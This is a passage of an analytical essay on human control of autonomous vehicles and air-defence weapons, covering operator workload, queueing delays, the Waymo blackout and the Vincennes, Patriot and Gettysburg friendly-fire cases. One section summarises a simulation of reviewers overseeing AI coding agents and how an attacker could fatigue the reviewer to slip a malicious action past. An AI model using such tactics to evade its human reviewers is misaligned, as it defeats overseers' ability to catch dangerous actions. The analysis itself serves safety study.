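Backup links make lost contact rarer, but they help less than they would if links always failed independently. If two independent links each fail 5% of the time, both are down 0.25% of the time. If each still fails 5% of the time overall, but a shared cause such as a power cut at headquarters takes out both 2% of the time, both are down about 2.1% of the time, more than eight times as often. In Tehran, a second radio would have helped if the network was full, but if the staff were overloaded, it would only have given them another channel to monitor.

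A commander closer to the scene can often answer when headquarters can't. According to the Canadian study, most militaries delegate approval for engagements to lower levels when the threat is high, and Iran probably did so that night, though not as far down as the operator. The operator would have needed no radio link to reach a commander in the launcher, but that commander would have been looking at the same misaligned display. Civil and military controllers elsewhere had the information that flight 752 was an airliner.

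Moving authority closer to the weapon therefore works only if the information is sent there too, before contact fails. A message to every launcher as each flight received its clearance would have been more useful than a printed timetable. Flight 752 got permission to start its engines at 05:55, more than 19 minutes before the operator fired. A timetable would not have been enough, because the flight left late after the crew unloaded some baggage.

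## How many vehicles and requests can one person handle?

A request can go unanswered even when every radio works, because the person who should answer it is busy with another request. The Canadian investigators of flight 752 thought this might have happened at the coordination centre in Tehran. A design that leaves the serious decisions to people therefore works only if those people can keep up with the requests.

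### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. The usual estimate depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to restore it.

FO = NT/IT + 1

If a patrol boat runs by itself for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can handle 10 boats. Nine run by themselves while the operator attends to the tenth, which is the "plus one" in the formula. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gives an equation of this kind and ways to measure its terms.

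The formula works only if the boats politely take turns. If two need help at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add a wait time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each boat waits 2 minutes on average, the estimate drops from 10 boats to 4. The wait includes time in the queue behind other vehicles and time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help.

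Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version displayed a table of text. The most automated used management by exception, arming and firing weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator reduced the estimated fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can control, by 36% to 67%. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version.

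Most of the waiting happened because people failed to notice a problem. Those delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in the queue. One version of the software predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder sessions, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. This shows that a display meant to save attention can take up more of it, though the percentages are rough because only three people used each version.

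Even the corrected formula may overestimate how many vehicles one person can handle. According to *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), neglect time combines how long a robot can run by itself with how long the operator thinks it can. In a user study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. If a wary operator checks each patrol boat after 3 minutes when it could have run for 9, the fan-out is 4, not 10. An overconfident operator who comes back after 15 minutes leaves the boat in trouble for 6 minutes. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, adds that older models cover only one person controlling one robot at a time, so they don't fit an operator who commands a whole group.

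### Forty vehicles in a queue

Fan-out is an average, and designers of a defensive system also need to know how many requests the operator will answer within their time limits. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes research that treats the operator as the server in a queue, like a clerk at a counter.

Suppose 40 vehicles each ask for a decision once every 20 minutes, and an answer takes 20 seconds on average. The operator gets two requests a minute and is busy two-thirds of the time. That is just below the 70% at which operators perform significantly worse, according to studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. The simple fan-out formula gives a limit of 60 vehicles, since each runs unattended for 1,180 seconds out of every 1,200.

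Let λ be the number of requests per second (1/30) and μ the number of answers the operator could give per second if always busy (1/20). The mean delay from request to answer is

1/(μ − λ) = 60 seconds

and the share of requests that take longer than t seconds is

e^(−(μ − λ)t)

About 61% of requests (e^(−0.5)) miss a 30-second limit, even though the operator has nothing to do for a third of the time. Halving the number of requests cuts that share to about 37%.

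| Case | Time each operator is busy | Mean delay | Requests that miss the 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 vehicles, one operator | 67% | 60 seconds | 61% |
| 50 vehicles | 83% | 120 seconds | 78% |
| 40 vehicles, half as many requests | 33% | 30 seconds | 37% |
| 40 vehicles, answers in 10 seconds | 33% | 15 seconds | 14% |
| 40 vehicles, two operators sharing a queue | 33% | 22.5 seconds | 27% |

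Ten extra vehicles double the mean delay. Halving the time per answer helps more than halving the number of requests, because some answers take longer than the 30-second limit even without a queue. With answers averaging 20 seconds, about 22% of requests would miss the limit for this reason alone. But the easiest way for a busy operator to cut that average to 10 seconds is to stop checking requests before answering them.

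The waiting term in the corrected fan-out formula also depends on the number of vehicles, so we have to solve for both together. In this example, the solution is about 30 vehicles, half the simple estimate. Even then, 47% of requests would miss the limit.

These figures assume that requests arrive randomly and independently, that answer times are exponentially distributed (many short and a few very long), and that one operator takes requests from a single queue in order of arrival. They also assume that the operator never rests and answers every request, even after its limit has passed. If the system dropped expired requests, fewer of the others would be late. Even if every answer took exactly 20 seconds, rather than varying, the mean delay would be 40 seconds and about 53% of requests would miss the limit.

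The assumption that requests are independent matters far more. If all 40 vehicles send a request at the same moment, once every 20 minutes, the average is still two requests a minute. But at 20 seconds per answer, only the first request is answered within the limit, and the last vehicle waits more than 13 minutes. Jamming or a swarm attack could easily cause such a burst because it would affect every vehicle at once.

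### The San Francisco blackout

Requests from Waymo's driverless taxis backed up on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage "created a concentrated spike in these requests", and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

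Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that cars stopped in place or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended service until the next evening. The company said in a statement in Smart Cities Dive that it had the cars park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and the company said they had worked well in smaller outages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waiting for an answer is a sensible default for one car at a quiet junction, but it became a hazard as the fleet grew, because dozens of waiting cars can block streets that fire engines need.

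Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power outages so they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also delegates more decisions to the cars. A car that would have sent a request at a confusing junction may now drive on without one.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also damage the network that carries the requests.

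### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The strongest field evidence that one person can direct a large group of robots comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on data from the programme's final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. However, the programme's drones often blocked one another over the launch zone.

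Two people took turns as commander over 12 recorded shifts, each wearing a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. On the main days they had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and other sensors recorded speech and background noise. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

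The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest spell lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

The 3% average is misleading because overload was concentrated in difficult periods. On the day important visitors came, the team launched as many vehicles as it could at the start. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, the commander was overloaded in 16% of estimates, as new orders and blocked vehicles accumulated. After they left, the figure fell to about 5%.

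The commander's workload depended less on the number of vehicles than on whether the system was working. The longest period of overload came when the radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to command about 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the same commander directed more than 100 simulated vehicles, and their workload mostly stayed within the normal range.

The commanders also blamed interruptions from colleagues, placing waypoints precisely, and having to pick individual vehicles by hand. One recalled "flying blind" when giving orders with position data that were at least half a minute old.

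The frigate's captain could tolerate a 3% chance of overload if it came at random. But network failures, blocked vehicles and questions from colleagues are all likely during an attack. An overload of 4 minutes 15 seconds also lasts longer than the 160 seconds the unidentified aircraft takes to reach the ship.

The study has other limitations. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft for visual workload. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, which relied on heart rate and breathing. The vehicles identified people and bombs by reading printed tags, so the commanders didn't have to decide whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a civilian.

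A commander also needed other people to change batteries, watch for safety hazards and run the computer that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET team, lists five human roles. That team's "swarm commander" planned the mission but left direct command of the vehicles to a separate operator.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of drone numbers in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing a few drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it.

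People tended to rate their workload at least as high after a small reduction in the number of drones as when the number had stayed the same. Taking two drones away from a struggling operator may therefore bring little immediate relief. The participants only watched for a missing drone, which software could often detect, so the trial can't show how many decisions a person can handle. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical because the number of vehicles one person can handle varies so much with the task and the interface.

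### When asking more makes a system less safe

Extra requests delay a person's answers and may also make them worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a person who reviews the actions of AI coding agents, which are programs that can edit files and run commands. Guard software gives each action a risk score and either allows it or sends it to the reviewer.

The simulation used 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. It assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If n is the number of reviews so far, the reviewer's reliability is

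r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25))

When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The guard wrongly allowed some dangerous actions, but the reviewer was less tired when checking the actions it received.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. With reliability falling that steeply, it's unsurprising that reviewing everything does worse. The best share to send for review also depends on the assumed capacity. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best share rises to 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions get through, compared with 39% when the reviewer sees everything. The model has no rest breaks, so 60 reviews in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 60 in a week. The results are a good reason to measure how officers' accuracy changes with workload, but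 they don't justify using the 64% figure on a ship.

An attacker could deliberately tire the reviewer. Turan also simulated one malicious action hidden among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious action got through 40% of the time with 50 harmless ones. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. An attacker could tire a ship's officers in the same way by making harmless contacts look ambiguous.

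### Plays, groups and priorities

One remedy is to let the operator give a single order to many vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the OFFSET commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes minor adjustments. For example, the commander could order a survey of a building, and the software would choose nearby vehicles with the right cameras. On the frigate, "screen the ship to the north" could replace separate orders to four escort boats.

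The OFFSET commanders' experience supports this approach, although nobody ran a controlled comparison. Their workload often rose when they wrote their own orders, especially if they had to select each vehicle. One described being "stuck in the mud" and unable to attend to anything else. Running a prepared plan took little effort, but the commanders couldn't easily change it when they learned something new.

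Plays also require software that recognises when differences between vehicles matter. In one test, the OFFSET software assigned real and simulated drones to the same tasks while staff were working near the real ones. The commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could hurt someone, and so lost the software's help when an error would have been most dangerous.

*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET system, in which the user commands the swarm as a whole by drawing on a touchscreen where it should concentrate. Each rover works out its own part, so the drawing takes the same effort for 100 rovers as for 10. But Hunt and colleagues point out that operators often still need to reach individual robots to diagnose faults. When something breaks, the swarm may therefore need attention one vehicle at a time.

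Software can group requests as well as vehicles. During the blackout, one confirmation that the signals were out across a district could have replaced many separate requests. But one wrong answer then affects every vehicle in the group. This may be acceptable for a change of route, but if a group of 30 approaching objects classified as drones includes a light aircraft, a single approval to fire on the group would also authorize firing on the aircraft.

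Ranking requests by urgency can shorten the delay for urgent ones while adding little for the rest. Suppose one in ten of the requests from the 40 vehicles is urgent, and the operator always takes urgent ones next, without breaking off the current answer. The mean delay falls from 60 seconds to 34 for urgent requests and rises to only 63 for the others. If half the requests are urgent, the delays are 40 and 80 seconds, so the urgent label has to stay rare. The software also has to apply it correctly, because an urgent request ranked as routine will wait longer than it would have without any ranking.

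### Fewer requests or more people

Pre-approving some actions keeps requests for them out of the queue. For example, the frigate's computer may change route within its corridor without requesting approval. Pre-approval works best for actions that officers almost always approve and whose consequences they can undo, because reviewing these requests takes attention but rarely changes the outcome.

The approval record alone isn't enough to identify which requests can be approved automatically. An officer who approves 99% of requests may be seeing mostly harmless ones, or may have stopped reading them. Even if the officer reads every request, the 1% they refuse may be the reason approval is required. A designer therefore needs to check whether past approvals were correct before automating them.

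More staff can greatly reduce late answers, especially if they share a queue. In the queue example, two operators who share a single queue cut the proportion of late answers from 61% to 27%. If each takes 20 vehicles and keeps a separate queue, the proportion is 37%, because one operator can be idle while requests wait for the other. However, sharing a queue requires both operators to understand what all 40 vehicles are doing.

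OFFSET's two commanders tried working together on the last shift, one taking the west of the town and the other the east. The commander wearing sensors was never overloaded and felt the arrangement had lowered the workload. The other felt it had raised the workload, partly because of the extra talking and partly because they had to work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary. This is weak evidence either way, because it comes from one shift with repeated network failures.

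Extra staff help less when requests arrive together. If all 40 vehicles send a request at once, ten operators taking 20 seconds per answer would need 80 seconds to clear the queue. Answering every vehicle within 30 seconds would take 40 operators, which defeats the purpose of having one person supervise many vehicles. The system will still need a safe default for requests that no operator answers in time.

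Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, note that earlier attempts to give each operator more vehicles, such as a programme for Predator drones, had limited success. They also warn against automating the monitoring to make up for having fewer people, because somebody then has to watch the automated monitor as well.

### Autonomy that adapts to workload

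With adaptive automation, the machine takes over more tasks when the operator seems overloaded and hands them back later. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The system adjusted its autonomy according to real-time estimates of their workload, and overall task performance improved. Oregon State University describes the use of workload sensors in the field with first responders as still in the future.

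In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) says the sensors raise problems of privacy and transparency. An employer could collect data to prevent fatigue and later use it in decisions about promotion or discipline, and junior staff may find it hard to refuse monitoring. The system would collect a lot of information about the operator, who might not know why it had just taken over a task. Operators could lose skills they rarely practise. Algorithms trained on typical operators might also misread neurodivergent ones and take tasks away from them unnecessarily.

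Longo recommends clear rules on consent and data use, and says operators should be able to see why the system's autonomy has changed and to contest or override the change. The data rules are practical enough, but contesting a change is harder during an emergency because it adds a task for an operator the system has already classified as overloaded.

Software should not widen its own authority to use force, even when an officer's workload score is high. Fear raises heart rate, so an enemy could push up a score that uses heart rate by frightening the crew. A high score could still let the software take over more of the steering, hold back minor alerts or call a second officer to the console.

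## Does a person with a veto really decide?

A second officer at the console won't prevent a wrong shot if both officers believe the same false report. Air defence crews have fired on airliners and friendly aircraft while someone present had full authority to refuse, and official inquiries have examined several of these cases. The errors came from faulty equipment in some cases and from crews misreading correct information in others.

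### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, William Rogers, made the decision to fire.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used and headed towards the ship. The airliner didn't answer ten radio warnings, none of which went out on air traffic control frequencies. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

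Aegis measured the airliner's movements correctly. The airliner was climbing and transmitting only a civilian code, yet the crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The F-14 label came from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query and reads the code that an aircraft returns. An operator had set it to query the area around the airport, and it kept querying that area as the airliner flew away. The equipment received a military code, probably from a fighter on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. A sailor then checked the flight schedule but missed the airliner's entry, partly because the room was dark and the aircraft had left 27 minutes late.

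The reports of a dive are harder to explain, and the investigators never reconciled them with the recorded data. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, points to a mix-up of track numbers. The computers had matched the airliner to another ship's track, 4131, and had given the airliner's old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending towards a carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, the crew answered correctly about the Navy jet.

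The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was then about 9 nautical miles away and closing at about 6 miles a minute, so it would have been overhead in about 90 seconds. A real attacker could have launched a missile before then, and the target would soon have been too close for the ship's own missiles. Captains in the Gulf also had the example of the frigate USS Stark, which held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached in May 1987 and was hit by two missiles that killed 37 sailors. Revised rules then stressed that commanders didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

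David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing steadily, detected none of the radar signals an F-14 would emit, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't pass this on to the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that the crew's mistakes probably hadn't changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have kept its first designation, "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the ship's default for unknown aircraft had largely determined the outcome before anyone misread a display. Under that default, the airliner had to show that it was harmless, but its pilot may never have known that the crew was asking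 him to do so.

### Patriot in 2003

Software played a larger part in the Patriot missile batteries that American forces used in the 2003 Iraq war. In March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) recounts that the battery had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The Tornado's IFF was probably not working.

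If the classification had been right and the crew had held fire, the missile could have destroyed the battery's radar and killed people near it. But nobody expected that kind of missile in the area. A deliberate pause might have let the software correct itself, or let the crew check with somebody else. Checking would have been difficult because the crew lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider picture of the airspace.

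On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how the software had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to readiness but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to make it fire. The officer had a veto but didn't realise that the last moment to use it was when ordering the launchers to readiness.

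The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the batteries operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile reports alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third would be wrong. The board also criticised the IFF system and the lack of a shared air picture, and it recommended more operator control.

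More control helps only if operators know when to use it. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla complained that exercises packed in so many events that "all it trains you to do is just react".

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

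The cruiser's crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had spent hours that night attacking the ships with missiles and drones. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared on screen as "unknown" because the ship's IFF wasn't working, and the people on watch didn't know that. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch team had just taken over from the previous shift.

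Shukla cites an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the week before the shooting, and five failures in the last five hours that nobody reported up the chain of command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own equipment.

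According to Shukla's chronology, the ship detected the two tracks at 23:23 and fired the first missile at 23:24, so the captain had roughly a minute to decide. Holding fire against a real cruise missile could have led to deaths on the cruiser or the carrier. But investigators found that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so quickly asking the carrier might have confirmed that it was friendly.

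People outside the ship could also have stopped the firing. The group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior objects. This is management by exception between people. The Gettysburg announced its first shot by radio, and soon somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Yet Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship fired its second missile about 40 seconds after the first, so even a prompt veto might have come too late for the second crew. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

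Investigators called the captain's decision to shoot "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and not voicing doubts. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little training with the rest of the strike group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

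### What went wrong in each case

| Cause | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Crew took an airliner for a fighter | Software took an aircraft for a missile | Crew took aircraft for missiles |
| Identification signals | Crew attached another aircraft's code to the airliner | The Tornado's equipment was probably not working | The ship's equipment had failed |
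| Information on display | Large screen didn't show whether the aircraft was climbing | Crew had no wider air picture | Friendly jets appeared as "unknown" |
| Training | Officers didn't confirm important reports | Exercises were unrealistic | Crew had trained little with the carrier group |
| Pressure to fire | Gunboat battle and warnings of an attack | Apparent attack on the battery | Hours of missile and drone attacks |

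These causes need different remedies. Since Rogers already had to approve the shot, a stricter approval rule wouldn't have saved flight 655. A screen that showed the aircraft climbing might have, and Crowe recommended looking into one. In the Tornado case, the software was wrong and the crew accepted its answer. On the Gettysburg, an equipment fault contributed to the crew's mistake. The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies since the shooting.

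### What the experiments found

Inquiries into disasters rarely show how the same crew would have done with a different division of work. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared such divisions in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft searching for targets. They worked manually, by consent and by exception. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, and the researchers didn't tell them which.

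Management by consent led to clearly better performance than both alternatives. This supports Cowen and Williams's preference for consent, but the evidence is thin because the study had only 12 participants. The effects on workload, awareness and trust also varied with the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and tended to be less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. The laboratory study of a dynamic control task described earlier found greater awareness when software selected the options, but the combined results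 of 18 experiments deserve more weight than those of one.

This suggests that the frigate's software should show evidence, such as "climbing, civilian code", before it recommends firing. An officer used to receiving recommendations may struggle to form an independent view when the software fails.

People's experience with AI also affects how far they trust it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more experience and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may differ among officers. Even so, a short course that makes officers comfortable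 with a system without teaching them how it fails could do more harm than good.

Confident advice can sway people even when it contains no information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had people identify simulated targets as enemies or civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing at random. In most cases where it disagreed, people reversed their decision, and their accuracy dropped substantially. The stakes were imaginary, but the participants had seen the images themselves, so they had more information than an officer whose screen shows only a label.

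At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The case that control is nominal

Bode and Watts (2021) make this argument most directly in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems. They argue that automation has reduced many operators to approving or watching decisions they can't properly examine. Operators may not understand how the system chose a target, may know too little about the situation outside, and may have no time to question the result. Bode and Watts also worry that decades of accepting this in air defence have set a low standard for human control of other weapons.

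Their point about precedent complicates the usual defence of systems like Phalanx, that they engage a narrow range of targets under supervision. If "supervision" comes to mean an officer who cannot tell whether the gun's targeting is correct, other weapons could meet the same standard with far more dangerous results.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator who had little control over a machine can still absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Requiring human approval could therefore make a weapon easier to defend in public without making it safer.

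Parts of the record support this. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that the leaked initial findings on the Vincennes faulted the sailors and cleared Aegis. In the Gettysburg case, investigators put most of the blame on the captain, although the IFF fault was fleet-wide and the watch hadn't known about it.

But Elish's argument doesn't fit either case neatly. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour, and no one on the Vincennes faced formal discipline. After the Gettysburg shooting, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited training. The Navy has withheld the names and punishments of those it disciplined, so outsiders can't tell whether it blamed anyone far up the chain of command.

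A badly informed decision is also different from a nominal one. Rogers and the captain of the Gettysburg were badly informed, but each could have held fire and chose not to. In the F/A-18 case of April 2003, nobody ordered the shot, so human control was only nominal.

### What people decide before the last minute

One reply to the critics is that people also control a weapon by setting its limits, choosing its mode and switching it off. Before the Patriot battery fired at the Tornado, people had written the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile and the rules for firing at one. British investigators criticised both. Officers had also chosen automatic mode for the battery that hit the F/A-18. Different choices could have prevented both losses without requiring anyone to judge in a few seconds whether the computer was wrong.

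This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is in control, but it also changes who should be held responsible for a mistake. If the important decision was a classification rule, investigators should examine the people who wrote and approved it as closely as the crew that followed it.

Another reply is that people make terrible mistakes without much help from automation. The operator who shot down flight 752 fired without the approval that procedure required. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, according to the US Central Command statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

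The statement attributes the shots to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a missile battery or a fighter. People familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM declined to comment during its investigation. If these reports are right, a pilot chose the targets, though it's unclear what the fighter's equipment indicated.

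On 4 December 2026 a US pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

These cases show that friendly fire can happen even when a person makes the decision. They can't show whether people or machines make mistakes more often, because that also requires counting the times each was right. Air Force Times cites more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack US Navy forces in a little over a year, and a fair comparison would have to include the attacks that crews stopped.

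A person can also be wrong when all the evidence agrees. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos writes that software that spotted contradictions might have helped, but that people should still make lethal decisions, especially in close combat on the ground. Ramos is more willing to accept autonomous weapons over the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less clutter, but the Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents suggest that aircraft can be hard to identify too.

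### What a real veto requires

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say meaningful human control includes understanding the system, having enough time to influence it and having the power to reject or change its output. The air defence cases help make these requirements more specific.

A designer should measure how long an officer has after the last important piece of information arrives, because the total time can be misleading. Rogers had nearly five times as long as the captain of the Gettysburg and still fired at an airliner. But the report of a dive arrived less than half a minute before he decided, which left little chance to check it. If a new report changes the assessment just before the deadline, the display should at least mark that report as unconfirmed.

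The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine's conclusion. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong. Suppose the officer reverses a share c of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the officer reverses 60% of its wrong recommendations and 2% of its right ones, the error rate falls from 5% to 3.9%. But an officer who sees only the word "hostile" cannot tell a right label from a wrong one, and so will reverse both at the same rate. If that officer reverses 10% of all recommendations, the error rate rises from 5% to 14%.

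The officer would make fewer mistakes by approving everything. Rubber-stamping can therefore be a sensible response to a screen that gives no grounds for refusal, even though it may look lazy. Giving more weight to wrong shots doesn't justify occasional refusals without such grounds. They do harm on average if the label is reliable enough to act on, and if it isn't, the officer should refuse every time.

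A second source helps only if its errors are at least partly independent of the first's. Carlson's crew had their own radar and reached their own conclusion, but Carlson had already heard that the aircraft was an F-14 and deferred to the Vincennes. A better procedure would be to ask the second crew what they see before telling them what the first crew thinks, which takes a few seconds by radio.

Training has to include contacts that crews should not shoot. If every fast-approaching object in an exercise is a missile, crews learn that approval is the right answer. They also need practice with failed equipment, and a way to find out at the start of a watch which equipment has failed. The officers on the Gettysburg might have treated "unknown" differently if they had known that the IFF could no longer recognise their own aircraft.

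Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. In the earlier example, a wrong shot was five times as bad as a missed threat, so firing made sense only if the aircraft was more than 83% likely to be a threat. An officer who expects three times as much blame for a missed missile as for a wrong shot may weigh that blame instead, which lowers the threshold to 25%. At a probability of 70%, this officer would fire even though the earlier calculation favours holding fire. The figures are invented, but after the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf knew that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews.

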